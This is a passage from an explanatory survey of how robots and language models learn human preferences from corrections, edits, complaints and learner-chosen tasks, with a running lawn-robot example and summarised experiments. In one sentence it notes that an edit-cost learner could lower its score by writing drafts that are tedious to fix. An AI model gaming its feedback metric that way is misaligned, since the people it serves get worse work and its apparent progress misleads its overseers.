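The effort term doesn't contain w, so it has no influence on which weights fit best. The robot also assumes beforehand that the weights are probably close to its starting weights w₀, which adds −|w − w₀|²/(2η) to the logarithm. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = w₀ + η · (sum of Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ) over all corrections).

Each correction therefore changes the weights by

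new w = w + η(Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)).

If a feature's value is higher on the corrected trajectory than on the planned one, its weight goes up. Apart from the step size η, this is the perceptron update, and Bajcsy and colleagues point out the connection to coactive learning. The step size matters here because the robot starts with nonzero weights.

In the three-route garden, the features are minutes taken and the share of the full damage, with weights of −1 and −θ. The robot keeps the weight on minutes fixed and starts with an estimate of 4 for θ. Let η be 5. The nudge from the middle to the corner lowers the damage from 1 to 0.4, so the weight on damage becomes

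−4 + 5 · (0.4 − 1) = −7.

The table follows the robot through this correction and two more. The costs are those the robot calculates with its new estimate.

| Correction | New estimate of θ | Middle | Corner | Round | Robot's next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle to corner | 7 | 7 | 5.8 | 7 | Corner |
| Corner to path | 9 | 9 | 6.6 | 7 | Corner |
| Corner to path | 11 | 11 | 7.4 | 7 | Round |

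After three corrections the robot takes the best route, and the person has no more reason to push. The robot's estimate ends near 11.5 partly because of the value of η. With η = 20, the first nudge would have raised the estimate to 16. The robot would then have gone round at once, but it would also have gone round when crossing could save 15 minutes, and the person would have had to push it back onto the grass.

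### Do people push less?

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a robot arm with seven joints that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or passed over a laptop. The participants had to correct each fault with as little pushing as possible. They performed each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way to pushes and then returned to its original plan. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm stayed closer to the desired behaviour.

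The participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales. The average score for understanding what the person wanted was 5.1 for the learning robot and 1.7 for the other, and the scores for collaboration were 4.8 and 1.8. The participants didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

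The experiment was easy for the learner in two ways. Each task had only one unknown weight, and the researchers chose the desired trajectory and showed it to the participants, who therefore weren't expressing their own preferences. The other robot was also a weak baseline because it couldn't learn at all. Losey and colleagues later simulated a stronger baseline, which kept the bend that each push made in its path but didn't update its weights. The simulated person had to correct it more often than the learning robot, which could apply what it had learned to the rest of the path. In another simulation, they compared their fast method, which keeps a single estimate, with a learner that tracked probabilities for two candidate weights. Normalised regret was 0.62 with the fast method and 0.55 with the probability-tracking learner.

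### Accidental changes

A person who corrects one thing usually changes others. The nudge towards the corner also made the trip 3 minutes longer. If the lawn robot had also updated its weight on minutes, that weight would have gone from −1 to 14, and the robot would have started to prefer slower routes. Similarly, someone who pushes a robot arm to bring a cup closer to the table may tilt the cup by accident.

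In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that the robot update only one weight per correction. Losey and colleagues give the derivation. Let ΔΦ be the change in the features, and let Jᵢ be the direction in which the features of the robot's planned trajectory would move if it changed weight i. The robot assumes that a person who wants to change weight i produces ΔΦ with probability proportional to exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|), and picks the i that makes the observed change most likely. Calculating Jᵢ takes too long during a push, so the robot assumes that changing a weight mainly affects that weight's own feature. It then updates the weight of whichever feature changed most.

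This only makes sense if the features are on comparable scales. If both garden features run from 0 to 1, the nudge from the middle to the corner changes damage by 0.6 and time by 0.43, so the robot correctly updates damage. But moving from the corner to the path changes damage by 0.4 and time by 0.57. The robot would then wrongly update time, unless the weight on time is fixed, as the corresponding weight on path length was in the simulations of Losey and colleagues.

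In one of those simulations, a person wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The person corrected the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the person made no accidental changes, the two methods performed identically.

The results with twelve human participants were mixed. Updating one weight at a time led to more accurate final weights in the task where the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle. In the other task, where only the height was wrong, the method protected the already correct weight on the angle but learned the weight on height less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants said they had less to undo. The two methods didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed.

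Both methods treat each correction as independent evidence, although a second push may only finish what the first one began. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to learn from connected corrections together. All of this work assumes that the robot already has the features the person cares about. If none of those features can explain a correction, the robot may learn something false from it.

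### When people step in

The decision to step in is also evidence. But people who supervise a real robot don't object to every loss above a fixed tolerance, though repeated IRL assumes they do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 2025) had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person supervised 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. The robot's planned movements would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the other half. People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and to give unnecessary ones to the better robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better robot too much and interfere too often with the worse one.

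A learner that relies on objections needs them most at the start, when it makes the most mistakes, but the experiment suggests that people may be least likely to object then. The participants had a reason to step in, since the researchers had told them that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

If people don't simply react to the size of the loss, the timing of a correction may reflect other things about the robot's behaviour. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald studied this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), using data from 120 people doing the same kind of task. They trained a neural network on seven features of the robot's movement, such as how directly it was heading for the correct hole and how steadily it moved, to predict when a person would step in. This network predicted interventions better than one that used only the efficiency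 of the path, the usual measure in Boltzmann models of corrections.

They then used the timing to work out where the person wanted the shape to go. At the start of a correction, the learner knows only where the person has grabbed the arm and which way they are pushing it. Adding the timing improved the learner's guess at that point if the data excluded corrections in the last tenth of the planned movement, but made it worse if the data included them. The timing didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole.

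### Comparisons from before and after

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned both the timing and the content of a correction into comparisons. They used 876 corrections from the same 120 people, excluding any made in the last tenth of the planned movement.

The learner can compare what the person did after intervening with what the robot would have done. It can compare the two trajectories as a whole, or divide each into 30 matching points and assume that the person prefers the corrected trajectory at every point.

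To learn from the robot's behaviour before the intervention, the learner has to guess how the person's opinion of it changed. Wang and Fitzgerald tried two assumptions. In the first, the behaviour looked steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment is preferable to the next. In the second, it looked better and better up to a peak and then got worse, and the learner has to estimate when that peak occurred.

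The learner fits a value function V to these comparisons, which scores the robot's state relative to a possible goal. It models the probability that the person prefers state a to state b as N((V(a) − V(b))/σ), where N is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. The learner guesses the goal by calculating how well the comparisons fit V for each point on a 40 × 60 cm grid. A second network uses the last ten seconds of values to predict the time until the person's next correction.

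The table gives average errors from the runs Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose their settings. The goal error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's probabilities are from a target distribution centred on the true goal. It is zero when the two match exactly.

| Source of the comparisons | Goal error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole trajectories | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
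| After: point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: rise, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

Behaviour after the intervention was best for finding the goal, and behaviour before it was best for forecasting the correction. Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the point-by-point comparisons with the steady decline, keeping a separate value function for each. The combination had the lowest goal error and the second-lowest forecast error, but it did not differ significantly from the better of its two parts on either task. It worked about as well for people whose corrections the learner had never seen.

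For the steady decline, comparing only neighbouring moments worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the recent values, the forecasts became less accurate for every method except the point-by-point one.

The learner had more information than it would have in ordinary use. Wang and Fitzgerald trained the value functions to favour the true goal, so the training data had to include that goal for every correction. Every test case ended in a correction, so the learner forecast when a person would step in but not whether they would. No robot has yet used these value functions to choose its actions.

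### Changing the surroundings instead

However carefully the learner interprets a push, it can't tell some explanations apart. Suppose the shortcut across the lawn also passes close to some potted plants. If the person pushes the robot onto the path, the robot moves away from both the grass and the pots and can't tell which of them mattered. But if the person carries the pots away and lets the robot drive the same route, the pots must have been the problem.

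*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes this kind of correction for robot arms. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the movement is acceptable. Since the movement never changes, the improvement must come from the edited objects. The person redesigns the environment here, whereas in Amin and Singh's work the learner did so to distinguish between possible rewards.

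FERRET learns a new feature from traces. A trace is a series of states that starts where the feature is strong, such as with the robot's arm directly over a laptop, and ends where it is weak. The person can produce one by moving either the arm or the laptop. The learner trains a network so that the feature's value falls along each trace. FERRET builds on an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which used only traces of the robot's movement.

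Ngui and colleagues tried two designs for the network. The relational model describes each object by its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's gripper. It scores the objects separately and combines the scores with a smooth version of the maximum. Because it uses only relative positions, moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the gripper right. The graph model starts from the raw layout of the scene and learns which relations matter, including those between two objects.

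They compared both designs with FERL in three simulated situations.

- **A laptop to avoid.** Every model learned this from movements of the robot. From movements of the laptop, only the relational model learned it accurately. The graph models marked too wide an area as bad, and FERL's inputs didn't contain enough information about the scene.
- **A laptop with a harmless cup beside it.** No model could separate the two objects from movements of the robot. When the traces moved the laptop away, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one.
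- **A laptop to avoid only when carrying an open cup.** These traces moved the robot, and extra ones showed that the person had no preference when the cup was closed. FERL couldn't represent the difference between the cups. The graph models did best here, with almost no error for the closed cup.

The test with the harmless cup is the clearest evidence for editing the scene, because the same network failed with one kind of trace and succeeded with the other. Nobody edited the scene in the test with the open cup, so that test shows only that the learner needs to know the properties of objects.

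An edit can still be ambiguous. Moving the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from the cup or closer to the edge of the table, so a learner that considers relations between objects again has several possible explanations for the edit. Ngui and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, that people could move an object only just far enough to make the robot's movement acceptable, which would show how much a preference matters. They made all the traces themselves, and plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

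## Can a language model learn a user's preferences from edits and complaints?

A language model can learn to write drafts that need less editing, at least when another language model simulates the user. Learning from what real people say in conversation is harder. Their complaints often show what was wrong with an answer, but training on them has sometimes made models worse.

Everyday use of a language model follows the correction protocol. The person gives the model a task, such as writing an email, and the model answers. The person then edits the answer, rephrases the request, objects, or carries on without comment. As in repeated IRL, the learner acts first on tasks it didn't choose. But the person only wants to get the email sent, and nobody has asked them to object to every mistake or to show the best answer.

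### Counting the edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) scores a learner by how much editing its drafts need. A draft's score is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the edited version. The learner tries to keep its total score over all rounds low.

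The paper's method, CIPHER, keeps a list of written descriptions of what the user seems to want, and it never changes the model's weights. Each round has five steps.

1. Find the earlier tasks most similar to the new one and fetch the descriptions stored with them.
2. Ask the model to merge these into one description.
3. Write a draft with that description in the prompt.
4. Let the person edit the draft, and measure the cost.
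5. If the cost is very low, store the description again with the new task. Otherwise, ask the model what preference would explain the edits, and store the answer.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, using GPT-4 as both the learner and the user. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences varied with the type of document. For example, the user preferred bullet points for encyclopaedia articles, questions and answers for film reviews, and an informal tone for emails to friends. The learner saw each document but wasn't told its type. The table gives the total number of tokens edited.

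| Learner | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all tasks | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with five similar tasks | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

A single description made the summaries worse than no learning, probably because a style that suits film reviews is wrong for news. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit a mixed set of summaries. On average, these people changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in those written with the true preference. But they applied a preference from the researchers' list, not their own.

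### Editing effort and regret

A learner can see how much the person edits but not its own regret, and editing effort is only a rough substitute. Even a learner that knows the true preference leaves some editing to do, so the total amount of editing overstates regret. Subtracting that learner's total, shown in the bottom row of the table, gives a closer estimate. By that measure, CIPHER removed 37% of the avoidable editing for summaries and 72% for emails.

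The number of words changed also doesn't measure how much each change matters. Correcting the wrong day for a meeting changes one word, while deleting the harmless phrase "I am writing to let you know that" removes eight.

More seriously, the cost measures how far the draft is from what the person settled for, not from the best possible text. A mediocre draft that the person sends unchanged has zero cost. This is a realistic case. In a trial described in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants who reviewed AI-written comments on students' work rarely asked for a new version, because they typically found the first one "good enough" and preferred to make small changes. A learner could even lower its cost by writing drafts that are tedious to fix.

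*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) defines regret for this setting, but bases it on how much the user edits. The best policy minimises expected editing plus a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Two assumptions connect this to what the user wants. From any draft, the user must have at least some probability γ of producing the ideal text in a single edit. And if the ideal policy is ten times as likely to write B as A, the user must be ten times as likely to edit A into B as B into A.

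### What one edit can teach

A learner can use a user's edit as training data in three ways: by imitating the edited text, by treating the edit as a preference for the new version over the original, or by learning to predict the amount of editing and reduce it. Misra and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for each.

Copying the edited texts works well only if people edit thoroughly. Under the paper's assumptions, editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's drafts and the ideal policy. Up to a tenth of the gap may therefore remain in the edited texts if γ = 0.9, and up to nine tenths if γ = 0.1. Collecting more edits doesn't close the remaining gap for a learner that copies them. The guarantee for learning from comparisons doesn't depend on γ, but it requires the drafts to cover enough of the relevant possibilities.

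They tested the first two methods with a simulated editor who applied either every preference or only a random few. Each model trained on thousands of these edits, then wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor. The table shows the average amount of editing as a fraction of the draft's length.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
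|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, copying partial edits of summaries achieved almost nothing. Comparisons were more robust to partial editing, but models trained on them tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before scoring. No method was best in every column, so they also tried a learner that switches between the trained models according to how much editing each has needed so far. It was never far from the best, but the same was true of the model trained both ways.

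In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) use only comparisons. They take the guarantee that Shivaswamy and Joachims proved for linear rewards and extend it to any method of learning from pairs. In their algorithm, CoRLL, the model writes a draft, the person improves it, and the model's weights are updated to make the improved version more likely relative to the draft.

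A second model, already trained for the task, simulated the person. In one version, it sampled five alternatives to the learner's draft and returned the worst one that was still better than the draft. In another, it rewrote only the end of the draft. Rewriting the last five tokens of a summary was enough for the learner to improve.

The learner also did about as well with noisy corrections as with clean ones. When none of the alternatives beat the draft, a noisy version of the simulated person returned the best of them anyway. By the end of training, over 35% of the corrections to summaries and over 45% of those to an assistant's answers made the text worse. These errors probably did little harm partly because they were mild, since the simulated person always returned the best alternative it had.

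Tucker and colleagues also compared corrections with choices between two drafts, the usual feedback in RLHF. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time when the model was trained on corrections and 56% of the time when it was trained on choices. These results don't show that corrections are a better use of a person's time, because each correction brought in text from a better writer and would take a real person much longer than choosing between two drafts. The advantage of corrections is that people who need the text may make them anyway.

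### Complaints in conversation

Many people never edit the model's answer, but write "no, the other one" or ask again in different words. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn from such replies without anyone labelling them. In the study's game, a person and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select. Afterwards, the original version of the model judged from each reply whether the person had approved of the selection. Chen and colleagues then retrained the game-playing model on the selections judged to be approved.

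Over six rounds of play and retraining, the success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The players had also gained experience, so Chen and colleagues brought back the initial model in the last round. It won only 33% of its games, so the improvement came from the training. Learners that also used the complaints did worse. A complaint shows that a selection was wrong, but not which of the many others would have been right.

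This game had a correct answer and a narrow range of replies. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied real conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly test models, and WildChat, where they use them for everyday tasks. They labelled about a hundred conversations by hand. From the fifth turn on, 109 of the 111 messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. But a language model asked to find the feedback in these conversations missed nearly two thirds of it.

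A complaint may also reflect a poor request. Requests that led to complaints were of slightly lower quality than random ones in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. Praise was no more reliable. LMSYS requests that led to praise had the lowest quality of all, and many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. The table gives their results with WildChat on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests.

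| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped with short questions but hurt with long ones, where Vicuna did worse than before training. With LMSYS data, Mistral lost even the benefit on short questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests already state clearly what the person wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow these requests less closely.

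Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They asked a large and a small model to revise answers with and without the person's feedback, and had another model check whether each revision fixed the problem. Seeing real feedback raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. They also had a model compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, this model preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

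This is good evidence that automatic judges undervalue feedback, but the figures for real conversations are shaky. Human annotators agreed well with the checking model on errors the researchers had planted (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but poorly on real feedback (0.24). The experiment also tested only whether a model can use feedback to revise the current answer, not whether training on the feedback would improve later answers.

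### Deciding what to keep

Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of feedback that should apply to anyone who asks the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan is stating a preference, not pointing out a fault in the recipe. But that comment may be the most useful part of the conversation for a learner that serves one person.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) sort the parts of each message into three types. A "Fix" is something that every valid answer needed, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy from cooking. A "Null" gives no usable direction, such as an unrelated request for a poem. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, while Specs train a second component that determines whether to refine the finished answer. In real conversations, only about a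 fifth of the parts were Fixes.

With simulated feedback, this method raised one model's average score from 49.8 to 53.2 on a 100-point scale. Sending Fixes and Specs through the same component gave 51.1, and discarding the Specs gave 51.4. With real feedback, the gain on new requests from the same source was only about one point. Li and colleagues found that feedback was relevant, specific and actionable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks and 50.4% of the real ones. Results from simulated people, including those for CIPHER and CoRLL, may therefore be too optimistic.

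The second component receives the task and the answer but no information about who is asking, so it learns what people tend to want for a given task. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a separate list of written rules for each person. Its model, SkillGrain, turns feedback into single rules and labels each as lasting or specific to the current request. Only lasting rules go on the list, such as a preferred writing style but not a correction to a name. During training, the model loses reward for each one-off detail it keeps. In simulated writing tasks, SkillGrain beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 1.6 points on average across three small models. Prompting an untrained model to sort the rules in the same way did not reliably beat having no rules.

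### A description instead of a reward

CIPHER and SkillGrain both store preferences as text, which the person can read and correct. But the learner can't tell from a description such as "brief, with bullet points" how much detail the person would give up for brevity. This is like knowing, in the lawn example, that the person dislikes wheel tracks without having an estimate of θ. The learner also has no region of possible rewards to cut, so the earlier limits on mistakes don't apply.

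The most accurate description of a user's preferences isn't always the most useful. On emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing matched the right hidden preference only 36% of the time, while a version that matched it 49% of the time needed about one and a half times as much editing. Different descriptions can lead to similar drafts, just as different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

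The formal protocols also assume that the hidden reward never changes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may evolve, but CIPHER looks up old descriptions by task similarity, not by date, so it can keep retrieving outdated ones. SkillGrain only adds rules to its list, so a new rule may contradict an older one that is still there.

The model's own drafts can change what people want to write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people writing with AI suggestions often edited the wording but kept the framing. Even suggestions they rejected could give them ideas that guided their later writing. The edited text then partly reflects the draft, so a model that treats it as evidence of what the user already wanted may be learning from its own influence.

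Silence is the most common response in some products, and it is ambiguous. In repeated IRL, silence guarantees that the loss was at most ε. But CIPHER treats an unedited draft as confirmation that its description was right, although the person may have been in a hurry. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, studies emoji reactions, which it describes as sparse and occasionally adversarial. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would receive a "Love" reaction and used its predictions, along with measures of helpfulness and safety, to train a chatbot. Love reactions rose by 28% in live tests, but the chatbot was trained to increase them, and the gain is little evidence about the people who never react.

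## What does the power to choose the task buy, and what does it cost?

A learner that chooses its tasks can fill a gap in its knowledge before the gap causes a mistake. But someone has to set up those tasks, and the person teaching it has to do them, even if the tasks would never have come up otherwise.

The lawn example illustrates the tradeoff. As before, θ is 11.5 minutes, the robot starts with the range 0 to 16 and acts on the midpoint, and only a loss of more than a minute counts as a mistake.

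If the robot chooses the deliveries, its halving search places θ between 10 and 12 after three of them. The new estimate of 11 is off by at most a minute.

If nobody chooses the deliveries, the robot makes a mistake only when crossing would save between 8 and 10.5 minutes, and it makes at most one such mistake. The person therefore demonstrates at most once, although other values of θ could require up to three demonstrations.

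If the person chooses the deliveries, two are enough. The person goes round when crossing would save 10.5 minutes and crosses when it would save 12.5.

| Who picks the deliveries | Demonstrations | What else the person has to do | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 3 | Make deliveries that may serve no other purpose | 10 to 12 |
| Nobody | 0 or 1 | Check every delivery, and bear the cost of the mistake | 0 to 16, or 8 to 16 |
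| The person | 2 | Think of two deliveries that settle the matter | 10.5 to 12.5 |

The robot needs the fewest demonstrations here when nobody chooses the deliveries, because it can leave θ uncertain wherever the uncertainty does no harm. The ranking changes if the robot must narrow θ to a one-second range. It then needs ten deliveries if it chooses them itself, while a person choosing them still needs only two. But a person who can find two deliveries that close to their point of indifference could simply tell the robot the value of θ.

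### The frameworks side by side

In four more frameworks, the person and the learner share the choice, or the person gets more of it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a framework in which a person and a robot act in the same task and both try to maximise the person's reward. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning (also spelled Kleine Buening), George and Dimitrakakis, 2021), the learner commits to a policy first, and that policy shapes the environment in which the person acts. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the learner proposes situations in which an engineer's reward function might fail. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) leaves the choice to the teacher and looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that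 would teach the reward function.

| Framework | Who chooses the task or question | Who acts first | What the person returns, and when | What the method tries to keep low | Can the learner identify the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated IRL, chosen tasks | Learner | Person | The best behaviour, in every task | Demonstrations | Yes, up to a constant |
| Repeated IRL, unchosen tasks | Nature | Learner | A verdict on every task, and the best behaviour after a mistake | Mistakes | Not in general |
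| Online inverse linear optimization | Nature | Learner | The best option, in every round | Regret | Not in general |
| Active IRL | Learner, from the states or environments available | Person | An action or a route, on request | Demonstrations needed for a good policy | Only what those states or environments reveal |
| Comparisons and other questions | Learner | Learner, by asking | An answer, on request | Questions, or the loss in one decision | Only what the available questions can separate |
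| Corrections and coactive learning | Nature | Learner | An improvement, in each round or when the person steps in | Regret, or the person's effort | Not in general |
| Cooperative IRL | Nature sets the task, and both choose actions in it | Either, or both at once | Any action, during the task | Loss of the person's reward | Not in general |
| Interactive IRL | Learner, through its own policy | Learner | The best response to that policy, in every episode | Regret | Yes, up to scale and a constant, if the learner can create any environment |
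| Assisted reward design | Learner | Person, by drafting a reward | A revised reward, for each proposed environment | Loss after release | No guarantee |
| Machine teaching | Person | Person | A hand-picked set of demonstrations, at the start | Demonstrations | Only up to rewards with the same best policy in that environment |

All the clear guarantees of identifying the reward function require the learner to control the environment or the task reward. When the learner controls neither, the theorems bound mistakes or regret instead. The counts in different rows are not directly comparable, because giving a full demonstration takes far more work than answering one question.

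### What only a chosen task can reveal

Ordinary tasks can permanently hide a preference. If every shortcut crosses both the lawn and the flower bed, for example, a learner can't tell which of the two a person wants to avoid, however many times it watches them. A learner that can choose the task can have one shortcut moved so that it crosses only the lawn, and find out whether the person minds crossing the lawn.

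Choosing the task also allows rare cases to be tested early. Suppose crossing the lawn would save between 8 and 10.5 minutes on one delivery in a thousand. If the robot takes deliveries as they come, there is a 37% chance that after a thousand of them it has not met such a case and still has its original, wrong estimate. This hardly matters here, because the eventual mistake wastes at most 3.5 minutes, but for a self-driving car the rare case might be a collision.

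A learner with enough control over the environment can also check whether it has finished, which a learner that waits for objections cannot do. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that for any reward function there is an environment in which the best policy is optimal only for that reward, apart from changes of scale and added constants. A learner with a candidate reward can create that environment and watch the person. The candidate is right if the person follows the predicted policy and wrong otherwise. The theorem does not provide a way to find a good candidate, since the right environment depends on the reward the learner is looking for.

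### What chosen tasks cost

The proof assumes the learner can create any environment, which Kleine Buening and colleagues call "very strong". Real learners have less freedom. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that moving an object or adding an obstacle is easy, and that driving a different car or at another time of day counts as a new environment. They also acknowledge that building environments can take a lot of labour, so their method can choose from a small new batch in each round instead of requiring the whole set in advance.

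Some informative tasks are too dangerous to run. One way to learn how a driver weighs a cyclist's safety against their own is to put the driver in a situation where they can't protect both. That can only be done in a simulator, where people may drive differently than they do on the road.

A learner that chooses its tasks can also waste its budget, Kleine Buening and colleagues warn, by reducing uncertainty about states that no good policy visits. If crossing would save 3 minutes on every real delivery, the robot's three chosen demonstrations were all useless. Even in the worst case, they prevent a single mistake that loses at most 3.5 minutes. Leaving aside losses below the tolerance, they are worthwhile only if each takes the person less than about 70 seconds.

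When tasks are not chosen, the person gives demonstrations where the learner errs. But those errors have consequences, and the person has to watch for them. Choosing tasks is therefore most useful when mistakes are rare and serious and a rehearsal is easy to arrange, and least useful when mistakes are minor and common enough to correct as they occur.

### Proposing the case that breaks the reward

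By this test, self-driving is a good setting for letting the learner choose the task. An engineer writes a reward function, tries it on some roads, finds one where the car misbehaves, and revises the function. This cycle may continue after the car is on sale. To find such failures earlier, He and Dragan have the learner propose the next road.

Their learner does not take the engineer's draft as the truth. It treats the draft as evidence about the true weights w*, and assumes that an engineer who has tested environments M₁, M₂ and so on writes draft w with probability

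P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β · Σ R*(behaviour that w produces in Mᵢ)),

where R* is the true reward and the sum runs over the tested environments. This is the Boltzmann model with drafts in place of routes. A draft probably leads to good behaviour where the engineer has tried it, but it may be badly wrong elsewhere. The learner proposes the environment from which it expects the most information about w*, and the engineer responds with a new draft.

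He and Dragan tested their rule, which chooses roads for the information they provide, on a simulated motorway where a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward had six features. They compared the rule with choosing roads at random and choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated engineers, their rule led to the lowest regret. They then repeated the comparison with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. On new roads, the experts' rewards caused the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the track, when the learner had used the rule to choose the earlier roads.

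The informative roads often didn't look difficult. On one nearly empty road with two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. On others the car only just avoided a collision, which no test for violations would have caught. The learner chose roads where the remaining candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour. It didn't search for failures directly, but the current reward was often wrong on those roads.

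The method needs a simulator and a supply of realistic roads, and He and Dragan have no proof that it will find the important failures. It also needs someone who can write reward functions, so it helps engineers but not customers who have never seen a reward function.

### Committing first

In interactive IRL, the learner and the person do a job together. The learner announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the person plans around it. By choosing its policy, the learner therefore shapes the environment in which the person plans.

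Kleine Büning and colleagues test this in a game called Maze-Maker. A person and a learner jointly control a cart in a 7 × 7 grid with three prizes, worth 1, 2 and 3. The doors between squares are locked, and the learner can unlock two at a time but doesn't know where the prizes are. The person does know, but can move the cart only through an unlocked door. The learner's policy for unlocking doors therefore defines a maze, and the person's route through it is evidence about the prizes.

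Their algorithm for a person who always responds optimally repeats four steps.

1. List the inequalities that all the person's responses so far imply for the reward.
2. Pick one reward that satisfies them, using a random objective.
3. Commit to the policy that would be best if this reward were the true one.
4. Observe the person's full response and add its inequalities to the list.

The learner acts on a guess and never sets a task purely to gather information. If the guess is wrong, the person's response may reveal the error. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that average regret goes to zero, provided that a wrong guess that leads to bad joint behaviour can also lead to a response that contradicts it. This condition is necessary because a person stuck in a bad maze might do exactly what the wrong guess predicts.

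After a few episodes, this learner had much lower regret than one that saw the person respond only to a single random policy. A Bayesian version with a Boltzmann-rational person also had much lower regret, even though the comparison learner kept receiving more routes through its one maze. In both experiments the person was simulated and knew the learner's policy in advance. A real person would have to discover the open doors along the way, so their route might reflect surprise more than preference.

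Planning is also harder for the learner when the person sometimes makes mistakes, because there may be no single policy that is best to commit to from every starting state. For example, a maze that guides an error-prone person well from one corner may lead them into a wrong turn from another.

### Letting the person choose the examples

A person who knows the reward can in principle choose better examples than a learner that is still guessing. Brown and Niekum calculate how few examples would be enough. The person's best policy implies a set of linear inequalities on the reward weights. Most of these follow from the others, and linear programming removes them. Each possible demonstration implies some of the remaining inequalities, and the teacher repeatedly picks the demonstration that implies the most inequalities not yet covered, until none are left. The lawn example has two inequalities,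 an upper and a lower limit on θ, and the person's two deliveries cover both.

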